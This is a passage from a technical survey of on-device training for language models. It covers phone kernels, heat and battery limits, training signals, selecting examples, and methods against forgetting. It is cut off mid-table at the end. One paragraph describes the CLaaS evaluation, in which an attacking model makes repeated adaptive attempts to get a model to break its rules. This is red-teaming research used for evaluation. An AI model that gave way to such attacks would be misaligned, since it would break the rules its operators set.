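Geyko and colleagues noticed that the backward pass on the iPhone took about four times as long as the forward pass, although the arithmetic suggested it should take only twice as long. MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, contained a fast kernel for this operation, but nothing called it. The kernel also had a fault that could make it read and write outside its own area of memory. The team repaired it, and MLX now uses it by default. With the repaired kernel, training on one user's 405 records took 1.74 hours instead of 2.55 and used a third less energy.

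In August 2026 they also examined ten other software packages for running or training models. Only one, ExecuTorch, had a fast backward kernel for compressed weights, added just a month earlier. Six could not do the backward pass on compressed weights at all, and three expanded the weights first. Someone choosing software for an on-device trainer should first check how it handles this pass, since a package that runs a model quickly may train it slowly or not at all.

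The same gap exists on neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed to run neural networks. The software for the NPU in many Android phones supports only the forward pass. Zheng and colleagues wrote backward kernels for it and left the adapter and optimizer on the main processor. In a direct comparison, a training step ran four times as fast as with well-optimized training on the main processor alone.

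They also found that weights compressed for ordinary use may give poor gradients. In a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the adapter's gradients differed from those of the uncompressed model by 18.8 per cent with 8-bit weights and 98 per cent with 4-bit weights. Most of the error came from recurrent layers, which carry a running state from token to token and so carry errors forward too. Storing those layers in 16 bits and the rest in 8 reduced the difference to 9.6 per cent. Geyko and colleagues trained successfully with 4-bit weights, but they used a different model, and their phone used the same compressed weights for training and answering. A maker therefore needs to test its own combination of model and compression.

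### Heat, battery and the operating system

Short tests make phones look about twice as fast at training as they are over longer runs. On Geyko and colleagues' iPhone, training started at 166 tokens a second and settled at 83 to 89 as the phone heated up. Half of the slowdown came in the first six minutes, and the speed was close to its final level after a little over half an hour.

Pausing training to let the phone cool did not help. Geyko and colleagues tried pausing for one second after each step, pausing for three seconds, and alternating ten minutes of training with two minutes off. All three schedules got 8 to 22 per cent less done per hour than continuous training. The phone did run faster after a pause, but each second of pause saved only about half a second of computing. Their explanation is that a hot phone already runs at the highest power its case can shed as heat. Chips usually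 do less work per unit of energy at higher speeds, so fast bursts waste some of that limited power.

An app also has little information for planning around the heat. iOS gives it a four-level warning but no temperature. After an hour of training, the phone recovered 95 per cent of its lost speed within six minutes, but the warning took 26 minutes to clear.

Training drew about 4 watts and used about 0.04 joules per token whatever the length of the run, so its energy use was predictable. The run with 405 records used 47 per cent of a charge. One with 550 records used about 80 per cent, and failed twice near the end when the team started it with the battery at 85 per cent. One with 987 records drained a full battery in 3.6 hours, with little more than half of its steps done.

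Plugging the phone in solves the energy problem, although training then ran 5 to 10 per cent slower. The harder problem is that the app had to stay open with the screen on. On this phone, iOS did not let background apps use the graphics processor, and an app lost access within seconds of leaving the foreground. Apple's own Personal Voice trains overnight on a locked device, so the hardware is evidently capable of background training. Apple's policy limits other developers' apps, and Apple could change it.

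### A night's training for the reply-drafting phone

The measurements give a simple way to estimate the cost of a nightly update on that iPhone:

time = 0.0112 seconds × tokens + 13 seconds

energy = 0.04 joules × tokens

Training on the owner's 30 daily messages three times means processing 9,000 tokens, which takes 114 seconds and 360 joules. The battery holds 55,600 joules, so the update uses 0.65 per cent of a full charge.

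A careful update would need more computation. Replay, one defence against forgetting, mixes older examples into the new training data, and using equal amounts of old and new material doubles the number of tokens. The phone also has to process the message that each reply answers, and perhaps some retrieved records, even if it trains only on the owner's words. In the histories that Geyko and colleagues used, a typical example with its retrieved records was about 530 tokens long for one user. The table uses that length for the fuller version.

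| Nightly update, three passes | Tokens | Time | Energy | Share of battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's messages only | 9,000 | 1.9 min | 360 J | 0.65% |
| With equal replay | 18,000 | 3.6 min | 720 J | 1.3% |
| Messages with context | 47,700 | 9.1 min | 1,908 J | 3.4% |
| With context and equal replay | 95,400 | 18 min | 3,816 J | 6.9% |

A phone that charges overnight can handle all four, if the maker's software is allowed to run then. They don't include the tests that the phone must run before it accepts the update.

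The time estimates are rough because the formula comes from runs of two to seven hours on a hot phone. A cool phone would start nearly twice as fast and might finish the smallest update in about a minute. The 13 seconds is also uncertain because it is tiny compared with the length of the runs used to estimate it. Energy per token could be somewhat higher on a cool phone, for the same reason that bursts were inefficient.

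Memory may be a tighter limit than the battery. Geyko and colleagues' method needs roughly 2 GB for examples of about 100 tokens and more than 3 GB for examples of 530 tokens. An app that has to stay below 2 GB could use MeBP instead. Training on 90 short examples would take less than half an hour on the older iPhone, at up to 18 seconds a step, if heat didn't slow the phone down.

### Android phones and microcontrollers

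Android allows long-running background work more readily, and researchers have trained generative models on several Android phones. Zheng and colleagues used two OnePlus phones with 16 GB of memory to train adapters for models of 2 to 4 billion weights. What they call a nightly update took 7.8 to 9 hours on the 4-billion-weight model, with an external cooler attached to the phone. The update has 1.48 million tokens, far more than one person's daily messages.

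Without the cooler, continuous training pushed one phone into Android's "severe" heat level after 18 minutes. Zheng and colleagues then made the trainer pause whenever the phone became too warm. With these pauses, the phone trained for 64 per cent of the time and averaged 27 tokens a second. At that rate, the full update would take about 15 hours, and the smallest update in the table above would take less than six minutes. The pauses kept the phone from overheating, so they don't contradict the iPhone result, which concerned speed. They also didn't alter the training, because the trainer saved its state after each update and resumed from there.

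This approach uses much more energy and memory than the iPhone's. It needed 0.23 joules per token, so the full update would use about six times the energy in the iPhone's battery and could only run on a charger. The trainer and model together took up about 9 GB.

Geng and colleagues' software, MobileFineTuner, trains small language models with up to 1 billion weights. They ran it on ordinary 8 GB phones and a faster one. It saves memory by checkpointing, moving inactive weights to storage, processing a batch in smaller pieces, and computing attention (the step that relates each token to the others) one row at a time. On the 8 GB phones, a Gemma model with 270 million weights needed all four techniques, while a Qwen model nearly twice its size needed two. Gemma's much larger vocabulary is a likely reason.

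Even on the faster phone, the runs took from 4.5 hours for the smallest model on a small set of science questions to 143 hours for the largest model on a broad knowledge test. In a separate timing test, a model with half a billion weights took 107 seconds to process a batch of at most 1,024 tokens, which is less than 10 tokens a second. Zheng and colleagues trained a model eight times as large about five times as fast, using the NPU and a cooler.

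Geng and colleagues also ran the closest thing so far to a field trial of nightly learning. For three months, 28 students wore smartwatches and used a health assistant on their phones. The app used templates to turn each student's records into 8,000 questions and answers, and trained an adapter on them at night. At the speed measured in the timing test, one pass over that material could take up to 60 hours, so training probably took many nights. GPT-5.5 rated the trained assistants' answers above those of the untrained model in all five categories of question. However, the comparison did not include an untrained model with the student's records in its prompt, so it doesn't show that training works better than supplying the records directly.

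*Hypnos* (Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel, 2026) deals with training on microcontrollers, the tiny computers inside sensors and wearables. Its system is a classifier that learns to recognize objects in images, not a generative model. A small chip learns during the day, and a charger retrains part of the network at night.

During the day, most of the network stays frozen and turns each image into a list of numbers. For each kind of object, the chip stores the average of the lists it has seen, which Guedes and colleagues call a prototype. When a labelled image arrives, the chip updates the average:

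new prototype = (*c* × old prototype + new list) ÷ (*c* + 1)

Here *c* is the number of earlier images of that object. To recognize a new image, the chip picks the object with the closest prototype. None of this needs a gradient. At night, the charger receives the day's compressed images, mixes them with older ones, and trains the last part of the network by backpropagation.

Guedes and colleagues ran the system on a reprogrammable test board. In a test with 50 objects, it identified 78.6 per cent of test images correctly. It took 7.8 seconds to process each image. They estimated from a chip design that the finished chip would draw 33 milliwatts, about a hundredth of what training drew on the iPhone.

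The network's weights take up 3.7 MB, whereas the phone's language model needs about 1.7 GB even when compressed. Averaging also works only because the chip has just a few objects to tell apart and someone has labelled the images. It could help a sensor recognize a new machine part, but it would not teach a model to write a reply. Dividing the work this way could still suit larger devices, since a robot's charging dock could provide the memory and computing power that the robot lacks.

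## Finding something to learn from without labels

Even a phone with the resources to train overnight needs training targets. Nobody labels the owner's messages and photos as good or bad examples, so the device has to take its targets from the data itself, from the model's own output, or from what the owner does after seeing a draft. Only learning from the data itself is self-supervised in the strict sense.

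### Predicting words and predicting noise

For text, the loss on a message is the average of −log *p* over its tokens. Suppose the owner writes "c u tmrw", and the model gives the three words (one token each, for simplicity) probabilities of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.2. The losses are 3.00, 0.92 and 1.61, which average 1.84. If training raises the probabilities to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the average falls to 0.34. The model has learned the owner's abbreviations, but it may now also use them where they are inappropriate, such as in a draft to the owner's bank.

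The loss trains the model to reproduce whatever the owner wrote, giving equal weight to favourite phrases, misspellings, old addresses and white lies. If the phone trains on whole conversations, the model also learns to write the other person's messages.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, note that models trained only to predict the next token can complete text but are poor at following instructions or holding a conversation. Developers add those abilities later with supervised fine-tuning, which computes the loss only on the response to an input. The reply-drafting phone can do the same, computing the loss only on the owner's reply, given the message it answers.

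Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, start from random noise and remove it in steps. In training, the device adds a known amount of noise to a photo, and the model has to predict the noise:

noisy photo = √*a* × photo + √(1 − *a*) × noise

loss = average over all pixels of (noise − predicted noise)²

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the photo remains after noise is added. With *a* = 0.64, a pixel of value 0.5 and noise of −1.0, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1.0 = −0.2. If the model predicts noise of −0.7, the loss for that pixel is 0.3² = 0.09. The device generated the noise, so it can compute this loss without anyone labeling the photo.

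A model trained on one person's photos learns how that person's pictures look, including tilted horizons and thumbs over the lens. Background pixels count as much as faces during training, so if the person's dog is always photographed on the same sofa, the model may draw the sofa whenever someone asks for the dog. Without captions, the model also doesn't learn which words go with which pictures. Another model could write the captions, but its mistakes would then become part of the training data.

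### Training on the current input

Test-time training adapts a model to the text it is reading at that moment. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) explains the idea with a toy model that has no other memory of earlier tokens:

1. The model predicts the next token.
2. The program compares the prediction with the token that actually comes next and computes the loss.
3. It takes a gradient step at once.
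4. The model predicts the following token with the changed weights.

Larger systems usually change only a small set of "fast weights", which serve as a memory of one input. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these from the pretrained "slow" weights, which stay fixed. Training in the laboratory sets the starting values of the fast weights and, in the version that *GradLev* (2026) describes, parts of the update rule.

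Many systems train the fast weights to reconstruct a target derived from the current token. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that this stores information but may not help the model predict the next token. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) instead uses the model's own internal representation at the next position as the target.

All of this is self-supervised while the device is in use. It could help the phone follow a long message thread, and it is easy to undo because the phone discards the fast weights afterwards. But this also means that nothing learned from one thread carries over to the next. Saving the fast weights between threads would bring back the risks of any other lasting update.

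### Training data the model writes for itself

Raw text can be poor training material even when the model understands it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, a system from MIT in which a model rewrites a text before training on it:

1. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. The list is called a self-edit.
2. The program trains a LoRA adapter on the list with the next-token loss.
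3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The share of correct answers becomes the score for that self-edit.
5. After trying five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the program trains the model to write more like the best one for each passage. It then runs a second round.

The team tested a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on passages from SQuAD, a set of reading questions. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in its prompt.

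| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passages alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passages and the untrained writer's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passages and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL roughly matched the much larger GPT-4.1 on single passages and beat it on sets of 200. However, the team chose SQuAD because the base model can understand its passages when they are in the prompt. A phone that can retrieve the right passage therefore has little reason to train on it.

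In a second experiment, using visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, a model with 1 billion weights chose how to vary the example puzzles and which training settings to use. The test covered 40 of these choices on eight puzzles, which the team had picked because this kind of training could solve them. After practice, 72.5 per cent of the model's choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before. A configuration designed by people solved all eight puzzles.

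Zweiger and colleagues also report that SEAL forgets. They trained a model on a series of passages, one self-edit after another, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy gradually declined over eight edits but did not collapse. The system had no protection against forgetting.

SEAL scores its self-edits using questions with reference answers, and GPT-4.1 marks the responses, so the method as a whole is not self-supervised. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes the update itself as either self-supervised next-token prediction or supervised fine-tuning, depending on the task. Scoring one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, and a full round took about six hours on two data-centre processors. A maker could run the scoring in its laboratory and ship a model that already writes good self-edits, so the phone would only need to do the first two steps.

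Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context. This would remove the need for reference answers, but a model that misread the passage might write questions that reward its misreading. Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also make its writing less and less varied.

Majority voting can also replace reference answers. In *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026) have a model solve the same mathematics problem several times and treat its most common answer as correct. They use that answer to train a set of numbers, about 0.001 per cent of the model's size, that goes ahead of the prompt. They retrieve this set later for similar problems.

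Some of these memories turned correct answers into wrong ones, so the system also answers without the memory, and a verifier chooses between the two answers when they disagree. Voting suits problems with one short answer. It is less suited to tasks like writing a message to a friend, where ten drafts may all be different but acceptable.

### Edits, retries and task success

The owner's reactions contain information that the model can't supply itself. If the owner edits a draft, the phone has two versions of the same reply and a record of which one the owner sent. A request for another draft shows only that something was wrong with the first.

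*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such reactions in public chat logs. In 109 hand-labelled conversations, more than half of the user's later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, detected only 36 per cent of the messages containing feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none.

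Praise was also a poor guide to quality. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised a model for answering an improper request. Training on better answers written in response to complaints helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) are more optimistic in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had models revise unsatisfactory answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for a large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for one with 8 billion weights. The smaller model, which is closer to what a phone can run, gained more. An AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's. Because the experiment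 tested rewriting, it doesn't show that training on the feedback would work equally well.

When a program can check the result, the signal is much cleaner. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a service that trains a model while people or programs are using it:

1. The model answers requests as usual, and a checking program gives each result a reward.
2. The service stores the conversation and its reward in a buffer of up to 512 examples.
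3. Once the buffer holds 32, a second processor trains a LoRA adapter on random batches from it.
4. The service loads the new adapter while the model keeps running.
5. It deletes an example after a set number of updates, or sooner if the buffer is full.

In the test, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights had to follow a set of rules while an attacking model, adapting to its responses, tried up to three times to make it break them. The model worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. The table shows how often it followed the rules, in per cent. Forgetting is the average drop from its best score on earlier groups.

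| Method | All scenarios, at the end | Groups not yet met | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2 | – | – |
| Past feedback in the prompt | 24.1 | 28.3 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9 | 37.0 | 8.3 |
| PPO | 49.0 | 37.6 | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 75.2 | 61.2 | 4.2 |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are standard methods for training on rewards. In self-distillation, the model learns to imitate the answers that a slowly changing copy of itself gives after seeing the feedback. The final score of 75.2 per cent was measured on scenarios the model had already trained on, so the 61.2 per cent on new groups better reflects what it learned. The prompt method was also a weak baseline, because it kept the most recent feedback instead of looking up the most relevant.

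With REINFORCE++, the final score rose from 31.2 to 43.9 per cent when the service kept each example for up to 25 updates instead of one. With a limit of 50, training collapsed because the old examples came from a version of the model that was too different from the current one. Self-distillation was still improving at that limit.

CLaaS ran on two H100s, and each scenario had its own checking program. A phone can check whether a calendar entry has the right date, and a robot can check whether it is holding the cup, but no program can check whether a reply sounds like the owner. Fallah and colleagues list a fully self-supervised reward as a future aim.

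| Signal | Where the target comes from | Strictly self-supervised? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | The owner's text | Yes |
| Noise prediction | Noise the device added to a photo | Yes |
| Test-time training | The current input | Yes, while in use |
| SEAL | The model's own text, scored with reference answers | No |
| Majority voting | The model's most common answer | No, although it needs no labels |
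| Edits and retries | The owner | No |
| CLaaS | A checking program | No |

### Choosing which examples to learn from

Training methods usually assume that each batch is a random sample of everything the model should learn, but a person's messages tend to cluster by topic. If a phone's owner spends a week arranging a wedding, most of that week's messages concern caterers and guests, and a nightly batch of 30 may contain little else. The phone also has to select what to keep before later messages arrive, a problem that *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) addresses for larger models.

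Qin, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling On-Device Large Language Model Personalization with Self-Supervised Data Selection and Synthesis*, proposed an early solution for small devices. Their program gives each question and answer three scores: how much information it seems to contain, how many of its words appear in word lists for topics such as medicine, and how much it differs from examples on its main topic already in the buffer. When the buffer is full, a new example replaces an old one only if it scores higher on all three. The device then prompts the user to say whether the answer was acceptable and what a better one would be.

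On six public datasets, this method scored between 0.28 and 0.37 for word overlap with the reference answers. Replacing stored examples at random scored 0.23 to 0.25, better than always replacing the oldest. Using only the difference score did worse than random replacement on two datasets. The test simulated the data stream on a server processor and took the users' corrections from the datasets, so every simulated user answered every question. The datasets also mix many people's conversations, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method learns one person's habits.

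A device could filter examples by confidence, keeping those to which the model assigns high probability or on which its repeated answers agree. This removes some garbled text, but also examples of unfamiliar habits, which are the reason for training. The filter also keeps mistakes that the model makes consistently.

Filtering by novelty has the opposite weakness, because it selects useful new data, such as a new colleague's name, along with typing errors, pasted legal notices and messages written by the owner's child.

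Asking the owner gives the phone information it can't get any other way, but owners will tire of questions and may tap "yes" to dismiss them. Those who answer sincerely may also approve of things the maker trained the model to avoid, as the praise in Liu and colleagues' chat logs suggests.

Even a user's honest answer can mislead the model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. When they used a model to sort real feedback, it judged that only 47.9 per cent should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A personal model should learn from the rest, but the phone can't tell whether the owner is vegan or has a vegan guest that evening. It could wait until the same correction appears on several days and with several people. That would slow learning down, but a note in retrieval memory could supply the correction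 in the meantime.

### Why a lower loss does not mean better drafts

Loss is an average over tokens, and most tokens have little effect on whether a reply is useful. Suppose a 100-token email ends with a fixed signature of 20 tokens. If training raises the probability of each signature token from 0.5 to 0.99, the average loss falls by 0.137. If it also halves the probability of the correct meeting day, the average rises by only 0.007. The loss improves overall, but the draft is more likely to give the wrong day.

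SEAL's results show a similar gap. Training on a passage lowers the loss on that passage almost by definition. Yet training on single passages raised the model's accuracy by just 0.8 points, and training on all 200 together lowered it by 0.5 points.

A first safeguard is to score each day's messages before training on them, as *GradLev* does with single tokens. Each night, the phone can score the new messages with both the current adapter and the base model to check whether earlier training helps with messages neither has seen. It should leave out replies that began as the model's own drafts, because the adapter that wrote them will predict them easily. It should also keep each conversation entirely in either the training set or the test set, since people repeat themselves within a thread.

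This makes the loss a valid measure of prediction, but the phone still has to test the drafts. For some held-out messages, it can show the owner one draft from the candidate adapter and one from the current system with retrieval, in random order, without identifying them. It can also check that names, dates and amounts match the conversation.

An AI judge is a risky substitute for the owner. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a strong judge compare pairs of revised answers to real users. In each pair, only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, but the judge preferred it in just 34 per cent of cases for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. On artificial errors, a model acting as judge was also less accurate on the problems it could fix only with feedback.

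A phone can train every night, but collecting enough blind choices to tell whether its owner prefers the result takes much longer. If the two systems were equally good, the candidate would still win between 40 and 60 of 100 comparisons about 95 per cent of the time, so it needs more than 60 wins to show a clear advantage. At three comparisons a day, collecting 100 takes about 33 days.

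## Keeping old abilities while learning new ones

The phone may train 33 times in the 33 days it takes to collect those comparisons, and any update could damage something that worked before. For example, the model may get worse at summarising documents or lose habits it learned from its owner in earlier weeks. Removing the adapter would restore the model's general abilities, but it would also remove all the habits the model learned from its owner.

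### How training on one thing changes another

A network does not keep each ability in its own set of weights. The same weights help to produce many different outputs, so a step that lowers the loss on new data usually changes the loss on old data too. For a small step:

change in old loss ≈ −(learning rate) × (old gradient · new gradient)

The dot stands for the dot product, found by multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the products. Training on the new data also improves the old results if the total is positive, and worsens them if it is negative.

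Even a model with two weights can lose an old ability while learning a new one. Suppose its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and training has set both weights to 1, so that it correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). It then trains on a new input, (1, 0), which should give 0 but currently gives 1. Only *w*₁ affects this output, so training lowers *w*₁ to 0 and leaves *w*₂ at 1. The model now gives the right output for the new input, but it gives 1 instead of 2 for the old one.

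At the start, the old error is zero, so the old gradient is zero and the formula predicts no harm. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step takes the weights to (0.5, 1) and the old answer falls to 1.5. The old gradient is now (−0.5, −0.5), the new gradient is (0.5, 0), and their dot product is −0.25. The formula predicts that the next step will raise the old loss by 0.125. The actual rise is 0.156, because the formula leaves out curvature, which is how the gradient changes during a step. Curvature also accounts for all the harm from the first step, so a dot product of zero before an update does not guarantee that the update is safe.

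The model could have learned the new answer without losing the old one, since weights of (0, 2) give both correct answers. Training on both examples together, which is called replay, reaches these weights. As *w*₁ falls, the old example's gradient raises *w*₂ to compensate. The model forgot the old answer only because nothing in the new training data depended on it.

### Protecting the important weights

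If the old data is gone, the device can try to protect the weights that mattered for it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, adds a penalty for moving them:

loss = new loss + (λ ÷ 2) × the sum over all weights of *Fᵢ* × (*wᵢ* − *wᵢ*\*)²

Here *wᵢ*\* is the weight's value after the old training, λ is the strength of the penalty, and *Fᵢ* is the weight's estimated importance. EWC takes this importance from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the model's output (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025, *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*). The usual version uses only the diagonal of the matrix, which has one number for each weight.

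In the two-weight example, both weights have an importance of 1. With λ = 1, the lowest loss is at (0.5, 1). The new answer is 0.5 instead of 0, and the old one is 1.5 instead of 2, so the model fits neither. With a stronger penalty of λ = 9, the weights end at (0.9, 1), which is closer to the old answer and further from the new one. No value of λ gives both answers, because *w*₂ stays at 1.

The diagonal treats each weight separately, but the old answer depends on the sum of the two. The full matrix records that dependence, and the penalty becomes ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2)². This lets *w*₁ fall as long as *w*₂ rises by the same amount, so training reaches (0, 2), just as it does with replay. But the full matrix needs an entry for every pair of weights, which is 225 trillion entries for an adapter with 15 million weights.

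Learning a new task may also change weights that an earlier task needs. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train a Llama model with 3 billion weights to summarise text and then to complete computer code. The most important weights for the two tasks overlapped more in this model than when a separate model was trained for each task, where the overlap was small. The team takes this as a sign that learning the second task probably changes weights the first one needs. The overlap alone doesn't prove harm, since shared weights can also help both tasks. Their method makes smaller updates to important weights, and they report less forgetting than with the methods they compared it to. Like EWC, it discourages harmful changes but doesn't guarantee a limit on how much the model's behaviour can change.

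### Replaying old text, or text the model writes

The phone can easily store the owner's old messages for replay. But it doesn't have the base model's training data, and the messages contain little of the science, code or formal prose in that data.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, get around this by having the model write its own replay data:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before the update.
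2. Give the copy nothing but the marker that opens a text, and let it write. A Llama chat model with 1 billion weights responded with texts such as a report of a medical trial, a piece on Cinderella and some Python code.
3. While training on the new data, also compare the two models' next-token probabilities on these texts, and penalise any difference.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each position, it is the sum of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*) over the whole vocabulary, where *p* is the frozen copy's probability for a token and *q* is the updated model's. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. If the frozen copy gives "thanks" and "cheers" a probability of 0.5 each and the updated model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

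Training on the replay text with the ordinary next-token loss is simpler than using the KL penalty, but riskier. Marek and colleagues tested both while teaching the Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing chips. Without replay, the model's scores on science and general-knowledge questions fell. The KL penalty almost eliminated this drop, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from another developer's public training data. With the ordinary loss, replaying the public data caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because the model was also being trained to predict unfamiliar text. The KL penalty only trains it to keep its existing predictions.

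An adapter makes this method easier to fit on a phone. The base model with the adapter switched off can serve as the frozen copy, so the phone doesn't need to load a second model.

Replay works less well when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens of text per weight, then tried to improve its Spanish. Even with the KL penalty, it could learn more Spanish only by losing English. A similar model trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without that loss. Makers often train small models on very large amounts of text, up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so that a model that takes little compute to run is as capable as possible. A phone's model has probably been trained this way. The Verilog result is encouraging, but it is the team's only test on a model that large. Their other models had at most 205 million weights,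 and most of their experiments taught a single new task.

Replay also has to cover a range of abilities. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) had Qwen models write questions and answers for four familiar tests, including school mathematics and general knowledge. They mixed these with the new training data, then checked the models on four other tests left out of the replay. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-weight model as it learned to identify a text's stance.

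| Training data | Change on the four other tests, in points |
|---|---|
| New task only | −4.3 |
| New task and replay of one test | −4.0 |
| New task and real examples from four tests | +0.9 |
| New task and self-written examples for four tests | +1.1 |

All four versions gained almost 28 points on the new task. Replaying examples from a single test did little to preserve performance on the others, and real examples were no better than ones the model wrote itself.

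Replay can limit new learning if it replaces new examples in a fixed amount of training. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical questions with replay, the worst loss on the other tests shrank from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but the gain on medical questions fell from 1.2 to 0.5. These figures are averages of only two runs. A phone that charges overnight can avoid the problem by adding replay to the day's messages instead of replacing some of them.

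### Learning from the model's own answers

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate text that someone else wrote, which may be very different from what it would have written itself. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, reduce that difference by using one model in two roles:

1. The "student" receives a question and writes an answer.
2. The "teacher", a slowly updated copy of the same model, receives the question together with an example of a good answer.
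3. For each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The example answer improves the teacher's predictions without making the teacher copy it word for word. On a task that involved choosing software tools, giving the teacher the example raised its accuracy from 42 to 100 per cent. The teacher's predictions also stayed closer to the original model's (a KL divergence of 0.68) than those of a model fine-tuned on the same examples in the ordinary way (1.26).

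A Qwen model with 7 billion weights learned three skills in a row through self-distillation and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, it began to lose each skill once training moved on to the next. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long.

On a phone, the model's small size is a bigger problem than the extra time. Self-distillation depends on how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt, and small models are worse at this. On science questions, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by seven points with 14 billion weights and by four points with 7 billion, but did worse than fine-tuning with 3 billion, the size of the phone's model. It also sometimes taught the student to write phrases such as "Based on the text" when there was no text.

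The method also did not beat retrieval at answering questions about new facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89 per cent of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Without this training, the model scored 91 per cent when it had the right article in its prompt.

### Changing only a few weights

LoRA leaves the base weights untouched, but it can still cause forgetting because the adapter takes part in every output and can disturb any ability. The evidence on how much LoRA forgets is mixed. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which it forgot less than full training but also learned less. When Marek and colleagues taught mathematics to a model with 205 million weights, LoRA learned less and forgot more.

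Sparse memory is a more selective design. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, replaced part of one layer in a model with 1.3 billion weights with a table of a million memory slots, each holding 1,024 numbers. For every token, the model looks up a few slots and blends their contents. To learn something new, the program trains only the slots that the new material uses unusually often:

1. It runs the new text through the model and counts how often the model uses each slot.
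2. It gives each slot a score, which is its share of these lookups × log(1,001 ÷ (*b* + 1)). Here *b* is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also used the slot.
3. It trains the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the test below, and freezes everything else.

Suppose two slots each receive 1 per cent of the lookups. If one appeared in 4 of the ordinary batches and the other in 900, the first scores about 50 times as high. The commonly used slot probably holds something general, such as grammar, so the program leaves it unchanged.

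Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent after full fine-tuning and by 71 per cent with LoRA, but by only 11 per cent with sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well. The team used a different optimizer for sparse memory because it reduced forgetting further, but sparse memory still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimizer. Training every slot the model used, instead of only selected slots, brought the forgetting back.

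A phone's maker would have to build the memory into the model. The memory's table holds about a billion weights, which take up 2 GB at 16 bits each. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding memory layers to already trained models, so the maker would at least not have to train a new one from scratch. It also reports quick learning with little forgetting.

The next table compares what the methods would need on a phone, assuming an adapter of 15 million weights and, for sparse memory, a memory table like the one Lin and colleagues used.

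| Method | Extra storage | Extra computation | Old data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored replay | About 4.4 MB for a year of messages | About double, with equal old and new text | The owner's old messages |
| Self-generated replay | Very little | Writing the text, training on it and running the frozen copy | None |
| Self-distillation | About 30 MB for the teacher's adapter | About 2.5 times the computation and 4 times the time | None, only new examples |
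| LoRA alone | About 30 MB | None | None |
| Sparse memory | About 2 GB | Counting and ranking slots | General text, once, to count slot use |
| EWC on the adapter | About 60 MB | Estimating each weight's importance | The old data, once |

Methods that keep no old messages are better for privacy, but they don't guarantee it. Trained weights can still contain traces of what the owner wrote, and replay text that the phone generates with the personal adapter switched on may repeat old messages.

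### Small, compressed and image models

Most of these experiments used server hardware and uncompressed models. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) came closer to the conditions on a phone, although its models also ran uncompressed, on a desktop graphics card. It took three models with about 1 billion weights each and trained one LoRA adapter per model on three tasks in turn: classifying central-bank statements, answering science questions and solving arithmetic problems. Each task had 500 training examples, and training used no replay. The table below gives accuracies as percentages, and its last column shows how much accuracy on the first two tasks had changed since the model learned them.

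| Model | Average before training | Average after all three tasks | Arithmetic, before and after | Change on earlier tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
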